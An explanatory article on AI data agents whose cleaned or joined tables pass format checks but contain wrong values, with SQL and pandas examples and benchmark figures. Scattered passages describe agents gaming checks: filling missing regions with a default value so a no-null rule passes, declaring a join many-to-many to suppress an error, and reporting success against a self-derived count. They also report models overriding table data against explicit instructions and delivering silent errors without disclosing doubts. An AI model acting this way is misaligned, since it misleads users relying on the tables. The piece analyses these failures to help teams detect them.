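# Format-valid but semantically wrong outputs from AI data-cleaning and data-transformation agents

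## What format checks can and cannot establish

A data agent is a large language model that works on data in a loop. It writes code or database queries, runs them, reads the results and repeats until it has a result to deliver, very often a table. Much of this work is data preparation, which means getting raw files ready for analysis. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides data preparation into cleaning, integration and enrichment. Cleaning covers standardising formats (turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407"), correcting misspelt or impossible values, and imputation, which means filling missing values with estimates. Integration combines data from different sources, which requires deciding which records refer to the same real person or product and which columns correspond. Enrichment adds labels and descriptions. Engineers used to do most of this with hand-written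 rules. Zhou and colleagues describe a move towards workflows that an agent plans and carries out, but they add that few agent systems have been fully studied in practice.

An agent can produce a table that has the right columns, types and number of rows but the wrong contents. These errors may go unnoticed because the checks that are easiest to automate concern the table's form.

### From raw files to a delivered table

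*DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a fair example of such an agent. It first writes a small script for each file that prints what the file contains, such as column names and types for a spreadsheet or a summary for a text document. A planning step then proposes a first move, such as loading a file. A coding step turns the plan into Python, which the system runs. The system then prompts the language model to judge whether the plan, the code and the printed result are enough to answer the user's request. If they are not, the system either adds a step to the plan or discards the plan from the faulty step onwards and tries again. It stops when the model judges them sufficient or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If a script crashes, a debugging step uses the error message to rewrite it.

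In a company the route is often longer. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to build all of it. The agent reads the connection details of databases, web services and flat files, writes configuration that copies their contents into a central warehouse, and waits for the copying jobs to finish. It then writes queries in SQL, the standard database language, to reshape the copies into the tables described in a specification. The person who later uses those tables often could not reconstruct the query behind the result, as Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*.

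### Schema, key and grain

A table's schema is the list of its declared columns, with their names, types and constraints. A type sets the kind of value a column may hold (a whole number, a date, text), and a constraint narrows it further, for instance by ruling out negative amounts. An empty cell has a missing value, which databases write as NULL. A key is the column or columns that identify a record and are used to match it with records in another table. A join pairs each row of one table with the rows of another that have a matching key, and puts their columns side by side. A row may match no rows in the other table, or more than one.

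The grain of a table is what each row represents, such as one order, or one customer per month. It is easy to get wrong because no column records it. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives an example of a short query that gets the grain wrong. One table holds revenue per customer, sales channel and date; another holds units sold per customer, product and date. The query joins them on customer and date and sums both measures. If a customer spent 60 in the shop and 40 on the web in one day, and bought one, two and three units of three different products, the join pairs each of the two channel rows with each of the three product rows. Revenue then adds up to 300 instead of 100, and units to 12 instead of 6. The result still has one row per customer and date, as requested, with numbers of the right type and no error message. Karayannidis observes that schema validation and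 type checking both miss the mistake, and so does a test on small data in which each customer has only one channel and one product.

### An orders table and its checks

Suppose that a shop keeps an orders table with 1,000 rows. Every order_id is unique, and the amounts total 50,000. A few of the rows look like this:

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C17 | 40 |
| 2 | C04 | 75 |
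| 3 | C17 | 20 |

A separate customers table supplies the regions:

| customer_id | region |
|---|---|
| C04 | North |
| C17 | South |

The shop asks an agent for a table with one row per order and the customer's region attached. The output should keep the grain of the orders table and add one column.

What would a team check before using the result? A good guide to ordinary practice is dbt's *Add data tests to your DAG*, the manual page on testing for dbt, a tool with which data teams build and test warehouse tables. dbt ships with four ready-made tests, and the manual demonstrates them on an orders table much like this one. Each test is a query that searches for rows that break a rule. If the query finds none, the test passes. Applied to the shop's task, with some usual additions, the list comes to this:

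| Check | Requirement on the delivered table |
|---|---|
| Columns and types | order_id, customer_id, amount and region are present, each with its declared type |
| Row count | 1,000 rows |
| Unique values (dbt) | no order_id occurs twice |
| No missing values (dbt) | order_id and region have a value in every row |
| Accepted values (dbt) | region is North, South, East or West |
| Relationships (dbt) | every customer_id also occurs in the customers table |
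| Permitted range | no amount is below zero |

A table is format-valid if it passes checks on properties such as schema, type, permitted range and row count. These checks are worth having because they catch errors that people and agents do make, and they take almost no effort to run. A repeated order_id means the table does not have one row per order. A region called "Nroth" means a misspelling got through, and a count of 940 rows means records are missing, if 1,000 was the right number to expect.

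The relationships test goes a little further than the others because it checks each order's customer identifier against the customers table. But it establishes only that the identifier exists there, so an order that should have C17 but has C04 will pass if C04 is in the table.

### Why wrong tables pass

A format check uses only the delivered table and, at most, an expected number of rows. Whether the output is correct also depends on the instruction and the source data. Suppose that customer C17 moves from South to North, the shop updates its customers table, and the instruction refers to the current region. Yesterday's output is now wrong, but it still has 1,000 rows, unique order_ids and valid region names. A check that uses only the output must return the same verdict on that table both days, even though the table was correct only on the first.

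With four regions and 1,000 orders, there are 4^1000 ways to fill the region column. Every resulting table passes all the checks on the list, but if each order has one correct region, only one table is right. The checks cannot distinguish that table from the others, so any confidence in the region column has to come from somewhere else. The number of possible tables does not by itself make an error likely, because agents do not fill columns at random, and a correctly written join gets all 1,000 rows right.

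Reconciliation compares counts, totals or keys in the output with those in the source. It is a stronger check than any in the list because it uses the source. Here, comparing totals would confirm that the amounts still add up to 50,000, but not that the regions are correct. The total is the same in all 4^1000 tables because an order's region does not affect its amount.

The team could write a stricter test, since dbt accepts any assertion that can be written as a query. The test could look up each order's customer in the customers table and compare the region there with the delivered one. This would expose a wrong region, but it is no longer a format check, because it relies on the source data and on an interpretation of the instruction. Whoever writes it also has to redo the agent's join, with much the same opportunities for error.

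*SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates artificial company data for testing data agents, passes all nine deterministic structural checks on its six smaller collections. A semantic evaluation of the same collections still finds that 3.6% of operators (single processing steps) violate the contract that defines them, mostly where a generated document gives a figure, a status code or a column description that contradicts the database, and that 0.9% of the required outputs are missing. These percentages are small, but the structural checks did not reveal the problems. The semantic figures are less certain than the structural ones because they rest on the judgement of a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They are also only indirect evidence about cleaning agents, because SynthCorp generates test data.

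### Silent errors and other failures

A table is semantically wrong when it is not the one that the instruction and the source data call for. The error is silent when the agent delivers the table without raising an exception (an error that interrupts the program), giving a warning or expressing doubt. The idea is older than data agents. *RITE* (2026), a test of e-commerce agents, uses a criterion from earlier research on tool use, under which a tool's output can be wrong even though it fits its schema and raises no exception. Each of its interventions therefore changes a single value, for example to a near-duplicate of the right entity, a shifted number or an out-of-date entry, and leaves the schema valid.

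With other failures, the user knows that something has gone wrong, even if not what. In the shop's task, the script may crash because the customers file has an unexpected name, or the agent may run out of time and deliver nothing. The agent may also deliver a file that the next program cannot open, or one with text in the amount column. Format checks are designed to catch these last two problems.

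Zanoli and colleagues counted these outcomes separately in a March 2026 paper, in which they ran SWE-Agent, an agent framework, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 warehouse tasks. Four tasks failed while the agent was loading the data. In six more, the agent stopped prematurely and the target tables did not exist. Nine passed. In the remaining 81, the agent produced tables, but some columns did not match the reference output, which the benchmark treats as correct. Not all 81 can be counted as silent errors, because Zanoli and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to the benchmark itself, where the comparison script was too rigid, a column description was ambiguous, or no reasonable reading of the specification led to the reference values. A mismatch also does not show whether the agent had voiced a doubt.

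*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without a condition for pairing the entries, so it matched every row in one with every row in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. A row-count check would have caught this if somebody had specified in advance that the table should have five rows. Silent errors were common in the paper's audit, where 405 of the 580 DS-STAR runs that scored zero ended in one.

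Some outputs differ from what the user had in mind but are still defensible. The shop's instruction doesn't specify whether "the customer's region" means the region today or the region on the day of the order. If C17 moved in March, an agent could reasonably put either North or South beside a January order. Neither is semantically wrong until the user specifies which region they meant. Dutta and Moharir likewise note that an answer may differ from a benchmark's reference because the two reflect different defensible interpretations. An agent that doesn't disclose which interpretation it chose commits a separate fault, which *Ambig-DS* (2026), by Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, found to be common in agents that build predictive models.

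### Deployment without a reference output

Benchmark evaluators have a reference output and can compare the agent's table with it column by column. In deployment there is normally no reference, because a shop that already had a correct table of orders with regions would not have asked for one. Nam and colleagues define a script's quality by comparing its output with the true answer, but acknowledge that a working agent does not have that answer. Their system instead relies on a language model's judgement of its own plan, code and results.

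*Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into syntactic and semantic ones. Syntactic errors are invalid operations, wrongly formatted parameters and defective pipeline structures. A program can find these before the full pipeline runs by checking that every column exists with a compatible type and that every operation has the arguments it needs. Semantic errors are transformations that run but do something other than what the user meant, such as filtering on the wrong attribute. The system checks for these indirectly. It generates several pipelines for one request and compares the results, tries a pipeline on a small set of made-up data, or translates it back into plain language and compares the description with the request. Any of these checks can expose a mistake, but they are only substitutes for a reference output, since several pipelines from the same model may share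 the same misreading.

The lack of a reference output also affects when an agent stops. The easiest stopping condition to check is that the code ran and the file passed validation. Under that condition, a script that crashes produces an error message and the agent tries again, but if a script attaches the wrong regions, there is no message and the agent stops. Retrying therefore removes crashes but leaves silent errors in place. Nam and colleagues similarly criticize Data Interpreter, an earlier agent, which used successful execution as its only evidence of correctness and, they write, often ended up with poor plans as a result.

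A small experiment by Dutta and Moharir illustrates how often a query that runs can still be wrong. They took 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark of database questions, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a query for each, directly from the question and the schema. Of these, 84 ran, but only 20 returned the reference answer. An agent that accepted every query that ran would therefore have accepted 64 answers that did not match. The experiment tested one small model and gave it no chance to revise its queries, so the results are weak evidence about stronger agents. Zanoli and colleagues note that researchers have found widespread annotation errors in benchmarks of this type, so some of the 64 mismatches may be due to faulty reference answers, though such errors would have to be very common to explain them all.

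A validation rule can lead an agent to make the wrong repair. If some orders come out without a region, the rule against missing values fails, and the agent can make it pass either by finding the right customers or by writing "North" into the gaps. An agent that writes "North" might be cheating, but it might also have misread the request or taken the most common region as a sensible estimate. The table doesn't show whether the error was deliberate, so calling it a silent error makes no claim about intent.

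## Records dropped, duplicated or matched to the wrong record

An agent can lose an order or count it twice with ordinary code. Filters, groupings and joins all have rules for rows whose values are missing, repeated or absent from the other table, and the code runs normally whichever rule applies. The rules differ between SQL databases and pandas, a Python library for processing tables, so the same step can return different rows in each.

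### Filters and groups that lose missing values

Suppose that the shop's orders table also has a status column, and that the shop wants the agent to leave out cancelled orders. The obvious filter is this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE status <> 'cancelled';
```

A filter meant to exclude cancelled orders, such as `WHERE status <> 'cancelled'`, also removes every order whose status is missing. According to *Comparison Functions and Operators*, a page in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, an ordinary comparison returns null, meaning "unknown", if either side is null. WHERE keeps a row only if its condition is true and discards it if the condition is false or null, according to the manual's *Table Expressions* page. The condition `status IS DISTINCT FROM 'cancelled'` treats null as an ordinary value and so keeps these orders.

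With grouping, it is pandas that loses the rows. Microsoft's *GROUP BY and Null Values* explains that the SQL-2003 standard collects all rows with a missing group key into one group. By default, pandas drops them. Suppose that 40 orders, worth 3,200 in total, have no region. A SQL query for revenue by region returns five rows: the four regions, and a blank one with 3,200. The pandas equivalent returns four rows, which add up to 46,800 instead of 50,000:

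```python
table.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

A check that accepts only the four region names would pass the pandas result and reject the SQL result. Adding `dropna=False` to the pandas call restores the fifth row.

Another grouping default changed in pandas 3.0. If the region column is categorical, meaning it has a fixed list of possible values, earlier versions return a row for every region on the list, even one with no orders. Version 3.0 returns only the regions that occur in the data, so a script that used to report zero sales for East may omit East after an upgrade.

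### Joins that drop records

An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in the other table. It is the default in both languages. In SQL, JOIN on its own means an inner join, and the merge function in pandas performs one unless the code asks for something else. An agent could attach the regions with either of these:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id, o.customer_id, o.amount, c.region
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id;
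```

```python
orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
```

Both drop any order whose customer is not in the customers table. The documentation of dplyr, an R library for working with tables, advises against inner joins in most analyses because "it is too easy to lose observations". In their March 2026 audit of tables built with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Zanoli and colleagues attributed 157 of 660 mismatched columns to the agent choosing the wrong kind of join.

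A left join keeps every order and leaves the region null where there is no match. If the agent then adds `WHERE c.region <> 'North'`, the filter drops the unmatched orders because their region is null. In an example from the PostgreSQL documentation, a left join on a three-row table returns all three rows when a restriction is in the join condition, but only one when the same restriction is in the WHERE clause.

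Keys can also fail to match because two sources write them differently. C17 is not equal to c17, C-17 or C17 followed by a space. If every key differs, the inner join returns an empty table, which an agent is likely to notice. A mismatch that affects only some orders, such as those imported from an older system, is much easier to miss. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) deliberately reformatted keys this way in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* after finding similar mismatches in company data.

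Tools differ in how they join rows with missing keys. In SQL, null does not equal null, so an inner join drops an order with no customer_id. pandas matches missing keys with each other, and its documentation warns that the results may be unexpected. If ten orders and three rows in the customers table have no customer_id, the SQL join returns no rows for those orders, while the pandas join returns 30. dplyr also matches missing keys unless the code sets `na_matches = "never"`.

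An agent may also omit the join key. pandas then joins on every column name that the two tables share. If both have customer_id and updated_at, an order matches its customer only when the two timestamps are also equal. NATURAL JOIN in SQL follows the same rule, and PostgreSQL's manual calls it risky because a new column with a shared name can change which columns the join compares. A script might work for months, then start dropping orders when somebody adds such a column to the customers table.

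### Joins that multiply records

A join returns a row for every matching pair. Fan-out is the multiplication of rows that results when a record matches several records in the other table. If a key k occurs a_k times in the orders table and b_k times in the customers table, the size of an inner join is

rows = Σ a_k × b_k

where the sum runs over all keys. The pandas documentation has a small example in which the key "foo" occurs twice in each table and so produces four rows. The shop expects b_k to be 1 for every customer, but the customers table may list someone twice because two branches registered the same person, or because it keeps a row for each old address. A left join gives no protection, since it multiplies the matching rows in the same way and differs only in keeping the unmatched ones.

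A join with no pairing condition, like the one that turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows, is the extreme case: tables of N and M rows produce N × M. In SQL it is enough to list two tables with a comma between them and forget the condition, or to use NATURAL JOIN on tables that share no column names. With 1,000 orders and 400 customers, the result has 400,000 rows. That would be hard to overlook, except that a sum can hide it:

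```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o, customers c
GROUP BY c.region;
```

This returns one row per region, as requested. If 100 customers live in each region, every region shows 100 × 50,000 = 5,000,000.

### A faulty join with the right number of rows

Losses and fan-out can occur in the same join. Suppose that the shop's agent uses the inner join above, with the source data in this state:

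| Orders | Matching customer rows for each | Rows delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 920 | 1 | 920 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 1,000 in total | | 1,000 |

Forty of the 1,000 orders have no matching customer key and are missing from the output. Another 40 belong to customers who appear twice in the customers table, so each of these orders appears twice in the output. The output therefore has 960 different orders and 40 extra copies, for a total of 1,000 rows, so the row-count check passes.

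An exact balance like this is contrived, but a team that accepts any row count within 2% of 1,000 would also pass a table of 985 rows in which 40 orders are missing and 25 are duplicated.

Some of the other checks on the shop's list pass because the orders are gone. Every remaining row has a region, and every remaining customer_id occurs in the customers table. The relationships test could find the 40 unmatched keys if it ran on the source orders before the join. However, according to dbt's *About data tests property*, the test skips null keys, so an order with no customer_id still passes unless a separate test covers missing values.

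### Uniqueness, missing orders and totals

The fault shows up in three checks. In the code below, `delivered` is the agent's output. A search for repeated order_ids returns the 40 doubled orders:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM delivered
GROUP BY order_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

A search for source orders that are absent from the output returns the 40 lost ones:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id FROM orders o
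WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM delivered d WHERE d.order_id = o.order_id);
```

The shorter version, `WHERE order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM delivered)`, can miss dropped orders. PostgreSQL's *Subquery Expressions* specifies that NOT IN returns null rather than true when it finds no equal value and the list contains a null. A single delivered row without an order_id therefore makes the search return nothing, however many orders are missing. A full outer join of customers and orders keeps unmatched rows from both tables, so it produces such a row for each customer who has never placed an order.

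In pandas, the option `how="left_anti"` returns the rows of the first table that have no match in the second. The option `indicator=True` instead adds a column that shows whether each key occurred in the left table, the right table or both. The tutorial *Validating a merge* warns against using `indicator=True` with the default inner join, which drops unmatched rows.

The remaining check is reconciliation of the totals. If the lost orders average 80 and the doubled ones 30, the delivered total is

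50,000 − (40 × 80) + (40 × 30) = 50,000 − 3,200 + 1,200 = 48,000

The difference of 2,000 shows that there is a problem but understates its size, because the extra copies offset part of the loss. It also doesn't show which orders were lost or duplicated.

Running only one of these checks and letting the agent repair what it finds is risky. If the uniqueness test fails, the agent can delete the repeated rows. The output then has 960 unique orders, and the total falls to 46,800, further from the truth than before. The repair may also pick the wrong region where a customer's two entries disagree. If the agent takes whichever entry comes first, the delivered table contains no record of that choice.

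The uniqueness check and the search for missing orders work well together. If a table has 1,000 rows, repeats no order_id and contains all 1,000 source orders, it contains each order exactly once and nothing else. If its total then differs from the source total, some amounts must have changed, for example through rounding or a misread decimal comma.

But suppose the shop asks only for revenue by region. The delivered table has four rows and no order_ids, so the team can't run either key check on it, though the four amounts should still add up to 50,000. To use the key checks, the team has to run them on the joined table before the agent sums it.

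### When totals agree by accident

The delivered total equals the source total whenever the lost orders and the extra copies have the same total value. With 40 of each, the two groups only need to have the same average. If both average 50, like the orders as a whole, the delivered total is 50,000 − 2,000 + 2,000 = 50,000, and reconciliation does not detect the errors. If a shop sells one product at one price, its total is the price times the number of rows, so a table that passes the row-count check always passes the check on the total too.

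The totals would otherwise rarely agree exactly, but teams often allow a small difference for rounding or late corrections. Suppose that order amounts have a standard deviation of 40 and are unrelated to whether the customer is missing or duplicated. The difference between the two totals then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 40 × √80, or 358. With a tolerance of 1%, which is 500 here, the faulty table would pass about 84% of the time.

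Comparing totals by month or day makes this less likely, since the losses and the copies would have to cancel within every period. Shorter periods make the comparison stricter, and comparing totals by order_id checks each order individually.

### An order matched to the wrong customer

Suppose now that the 40 unmatched orders came from a shop the company bought. That shop's customer numbers start with D, while the company's start with C, and the customers table covers only the company's original customers. The agent sees that D17 has no match, assumes the letter is just formatting, and strips it from the keys in both tables. D17 and C17 both become 17, so D17's orders are matched to customer C17. The agent also merges the duplicate entries in the customers table, so each order now has exactly one match.

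The output passes all three checks. It has 1,000 unique order_ids, no source order is missing, and the amounts total 50,000. But 40 orders have another customer's region. If customers are spread evenly over the four regions, about ten of those regions will be correct by chance and the other 30 or so will be wrong.

| Fault in the delivered table | Row count | Unique order_id | Missing orders | Total |
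|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 orders lost | 960, fails | passes | 40 found | 46,800, fails |
| 40 orders doubled | 1,040, fails | 40 found | passes | 51,200, fails |
| 40 lost and 40 doubled, averaging 80 and 30 | passes | 40 found | 40 found | 48,000, fails |
| 40 lost and 40 doubled, with equal averages | passes | 40 found | 40 found | passes |
| 40 matched to the wrong customer | passes | passes | passes | passes |

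Reviewing the code may not reveal the error either, because code that wrongly strips a letter from a key looks much like code that correctly strips the hyphen when one system writes C-17 and the other C17. The reviewer also needs to know whether the letter matters in the two businesses' records.

A check that can expose the error compares a second attribute, one that occurs in both sources and played no part in the join. If the orders and the customers table both record a name, the agent can carry the two names into a working table and list the rows where they differ:

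```sql
SELECT order_id, name_on_order, name_in_customers
FROM joined
WHERE name_on_order IS DISTINCT FROM name_in_customers;
```

If the query used `<>` instead of `IS DISTINCT FROM`, a row with a missing name would drop out of the list, and the unverified pair would appear to agree. `IS DISTINCT FROM` still treats two missing names as equal, so the team should count those pairs separately.

The comparison will produce false alarms. People change their names, use nicknames or order on behalf of others, and two systems may spell the same name differently. An agent that relaxes the comparison to get rid of these alarms will also accept more wrong matches.

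Dates can help detect wrong matches where names are unreliable. For example, an order from 2023 should not belong to a customer who registered in 2025. If 30% of the wrong matches produce an impossible date like this, the check will catch about 12 of the 40. That is enough to reveal the fault, but correcting only those rows would leave the other 28 or so wrong. Agreement on an attribute with few possible values is weaker evidence that a match is correct. If half the customers are private and half are businesses, a random wrong match agrees on customer type half the time.

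The check needs such an attribute. The original orders table has none, only order_id, customer_id and amount, so the shop would need another source, such as delivery records. Looking up each region again by the stripped customer number would only repeat the wrong match.

### Declaring what the join should do

An agent can also state before the join how many matches each row should have, so that the library stops if the data disagree. This is declared join cardinality. The shop's join should be many-to-one, since many orders may belong to one customer but no order belongs to two. In pandas the declaration looks like this:

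```python
orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id", how="left",
             validate="many_to_one", indicator=True)
```

If the customers table repeats a customer_id, the merge's `validate` option raises an exception, so the agent has to deal with the error. Without `validate`, pandas doesn't check for repeated keys and would silently duplicate that customer's orders. The check covers the whole customers table, so the merge also fails on a duplicate customer who has no orders.

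Many-to-one means at most one match, so the declaration says nothing about orders that have none. In the pandas code, the left join keeps those orders and the indicator column marks them, but someone still has to read it. dplyr has a separate option, `unmatched = "error"`, which is easy to misuse. In a left join it examines only the customers table, because a left join cannot drop orders. It would therefore stop on a customer who has never ordered anything and accept all 40 orders without a customer. The shop's requirement needs an inner join with separate settings for the two tables:

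```r
inner_join(orders, customers, by = join_by(customer_id),
           relationship = "many-to-one",
           unmatched = c("error", "drop"))
```

This stops if any order matches no customer or more than one, but it allows customers without orders. An inner join is safer than a left join here, despite dplyr's general advice.

dplyr warns when rows on both sides have several matches, even if the code doesn't declare a relationship. The shop's join would trigger the warning because C17 has two orders and some other customers have two entries. The documentation still recommends declaring the relationship in production code so that unexpected data cause an immediate error.

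An agent can get past the error by declaring the join many-to-many, since pandas then performs no check and dplyr stops warning. A reviewer should therefore ask for a reason wherever that setting appears. PostgreSQL's join syntax has no way to declare how many matches are expected, so an agent that writes SQL has to search the customers table for repeated keys before joining. If it only has to check whether an order's customer exists, it can use EXISTS, which returns each order at most once, however many entries the customer has.

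None of these declarations would catch the confusion between D17 and C17. Each order there has exactly one match, as declared.

### Filters that should remove rows

Sometimes a smaller table is correct. Suppose the shop wants the regions attached and cancelled orders left out. Of the 1,000 orders, 60 have the status "cancelled" and 25 have no status. The search for missing orders would now flag a correct output as faulty because it lists every cancelled order, but switching it off would let accidental losses through. The team needs an expected loss, the number of source rows the agent is instructed to remove. Here it is 60, so the output should have 940 rows, including the 25 with no status.

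The filter from the start of this section, `status <> 'cancelled'`, returns 915 orders instead of 940 because it also drops the 25 orders with no status. Comparing the output count with an expected count exposes the error only if the agent calculates the expected count by subtracting the cancelled orders from the total. If it instead counts the orders that satisfy its own filter, both counts are 915 and the agent reports success.

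Nor would a general allowance help. A rule that a filter may remove up to 10% of the rows would accept the loss of 85 orders without distinguishing the 60 cancelled ones from the 25 others. An exact count can also mislead if the agent filters on the wrong status and happens to remove 60 orders. It is safer to check which orders are gone. Adding one condition to the earlier search does this:

```sql
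AND o.status IS DISTINCT FROM 'cancelled'
```

The search now lists only orders that are missing for no stated reason. It should return nothing, but here it returns the 25. It's unclear from the instruction whether those orders belong in the table, so the agent should report them to the shop rather than let the filter drop them. The agent should also report the 40 orders without a matching customer. If all 40 are guest purchases, the shop may be content to leave them out, but it should then add that exclusion to the instruction so that the check separates them from any other missing orders.

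## Wrong imputation and harmful corrections

An agent can make a table wrong by filling a gap with a poor estimate or "correcting" an entry that was right. The table can still contain every order exactly once, with the right customer. Checks on its keys pass because neither change adds or removes a row.

### Why a value is missing

How good an estimate is depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, a distinction that *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) credits to work by Rubin in 1976. Suppose that a temperature sensor on a machine should have recorded 100 readings, and some are missing:

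| Mechanism | What the gaps depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | nothing in the data | the radio link drops out now and then |
| Missing at random | only values that the file contains | the link fails more often at night, and the file records the time |
| Missing not at random | the missing value itself, or something unrecorded | the sensor cuts out when the machine is very hot |

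The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps do follow a pattern. But the recorded columns explain that pattern, so an agent can correct for it. Suppose 50 daytime readings average 70 degrees, 50 night readings average 30, and link failures erase 30 of the night readings at random. The remaining 70 readings average about 58.6, although the true average is 50. Filling each gap with the average of the remaining night readings brings the overall average back to about 50.

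Dropping the incomplete rows would leave the average at 58.6. According to *Causal and Counterfactual Views*, dropping them is generally justified only if values are missing completely at random. If they are missing not at random, no method can recover the average from the observed data without further assumptions.

### Filling gaps with the mean

Suppose now that the sensor cuts out in the heat. Eighty of the 100 readings are present, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The other 20 are missing because they were high. Their true mean is 90, with the same spread. For all 100 readings, the correct figures are

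mean = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58

standard deviation = √(10² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 40²) = √356 ≈ 18.9

The second term under the root comes from the distance of 40 degrees between the two groups. An agent that fills every gap with the observed mean removes that term, and the 20 filled cells add no spread of their own:

| Treatment of the gaps | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 58 | 18.9 |
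| Filled with the mean | 50 | √80 ≈ 8.9 |
| Rows dropped | 50 | 10 |
| Filled with random draws from the observed readings | about 50 | about 10 |

The filled column has 100 numbers in the permitted range and no missing values, so nothing in it shows that some were imputed. An analyst who treats all 100 as measurements would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 48.2 to 51.8, which doesn't contain 58.

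You can't tell from the 80 observed readings that the missing ones were high. If the missing readings average m, the full average is 40 + 0.2 × m, and the column contains no information about m. Random link failures (m = 50) and a sensor that cuts out in the heat (m = 90) could leave the same 80 numbers. If the sensor can register anything from 0 to 150 degrees, the true average could be anywhere from 40 to 70. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) points out that nobody can validate a model of the gaps against the data, because that would require the missing readings.

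Other columns can help rule out some explanations for why values are missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes a 1988 test by Little that can refute the assumption that values are missing completely at random. Rubin's version of "missing at random" is untestable, but a version defined for whole columns can be tested when at least two columns have gaps, although passing the test does not verify it. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) explains such tests by counting parameters. For two yes-or-no columns with gaps, the observed table has eight free proportions, while the models examined there have only seven parameters, so some possible tables cannot fit them. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) describes other mechanisms that no test on the observed data can tell apart.

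The agent therefore needs information from outside the column, such as the sensor's manual or a second sensor on the same machine. It should also check whether the gaps were in the source, since its own code may have created them by failing to parse some entries.

### Corrections that damage valid values

An order worth 4,000 stands out in a table where the average is 50. It may be a typing error, or a company may have bought 80 items at once. If the order is genuine and the agent caps it at 200 as an outlier, the total falls by 3,800. Reconciling the totals would reveal the change.

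Other harmful corrections leave the total unchanged. The agent may merge "returned" and "refused" into one order status, although the shop uses "refused" for parcels that customers never accepted. It may mistake a delivery weight of 5 kilograms for 5 pounds and convert it to 2.27 kilograms, which is also plausible. It may also merge two customers named Ana Silva who share an address but are mother and daughter. Ten such merges would reduce 400 customers to 390 and raise average spending from 125 to about 128, while revenue stays at 50,000.

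Such damage is older than language models. Zhou and colleagues describe rule-based pipelines that introduced new errors while correcting old ones. A language model adds another source of harmful corrections, which is its knowledge of the world. To measure this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, put real film titles into a table and assigned them the wrong directors, for example Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. The reference output contained the same assigned names, so the correct action was to leave them alone. Each model saw the table twice, once with an ordinary cleaning prompt and once with an instruction to favour the table over its own knowledge. The counts below cover only films that the model knew:

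| Model | Films | Rewritten, ordinary prompt | Rewritten, told to favour the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57 | 53 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 | 57 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57 | 39 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57 | 56 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55 | 38 | 35 |

The results for the ordinary prompt are debatable evidence of harm, since many users would want an agent to correct a table that credits *Taken* to Kubrick. The rewrites in the last column are better evidence because they contradict an explicit instruction. That instruction worked fully for one commercial model and partly for the other three. The models changed assigned cities much less often, in at most 4% of hospitals and 14% of breweries under the ordinary prompt. A shop's customers are also less famous than films, so an agent has fewer outside facts with which to replace their data.

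A conversion can also be arithmetically right and still give the wrong value. In a film table that combines two websites, Yang and colleagues found 105 running times in hours and minutes where the reference had minutes. Converting them to minutes gave the reference value in 50 cases. In the other 55 it gave a different value, because the running times came from one website and the reference values from the other.

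### Repair precision and recall

Two ratios summarise how well an agent repairs a table. Let E be the number of wrong cells, P the number of cells the agent changes, and R the number of wrong cells it sets to the right value:

repair precision = R / P

repair recall = R / E

Suppose a table has 100 wrong cells. An agent changes 150 cells, correcting 90 of the wrong ones and introducing errors into 60 valid ones. Its precision is 90/150, or 60%, and its recall is 90%. The table now has 100 − 90 + 60 = 70 wrong cells, so the 150 changes have reduced the number of errors by only 30. The 60 new errors may also be harder to find than the original ones, because an agent usually writes plausible values.

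An agent can add many errors to a table even if it damages a small share of the valid cells. For example, if 3,900 of a table's 4,000 cells are valid and the agent damages 1.5% of those, it adds about 59 errors to a table that started with 100.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.72 here. A more cautious agent that makes 50 changes, all correct, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. It scores lower but leaves 50 wrong cells instead of 70. A team that wants the fewest errors should therefore count the wrong cells that remain.

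Definitions of repair also vary. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026) defines it as changing only cells that an earlier step has already identified as wrong. If that step made no mistakes, the repair can't damage valid cells, and the score doesn't measure how an agent would choose which cells to change.

### Cleaning without a clean reference

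Fadlallah's *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (August 2026) tested which capabilities help an agent that has no reference output. It compared seven configurations on three datasets (credit applications, patient records and radiation measurements). Each configuration ran three times on the original version of each dataset and three times on a version with injected errors, for a total of 126 runs. Each corrupted version contained 30 or 33 errors and five unusual but valid values. One configuration was a conventional program without a language model. The other six used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and five of these formed a sequence in which each added a capability to the one before.

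| Configuration | Detection F1 | Repairs with the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional checks, no language model | 0.561 | 0% |
| Model with column names and sample rows | 0.013 | 0% |
| Model with statistical summaries | 0.307 | 0% |
| + Python checks | 0.402 | 2.8% |
| + retrieved documents | 0.407 | 0% |
| + ranking of sources | 0.376 | 0% |
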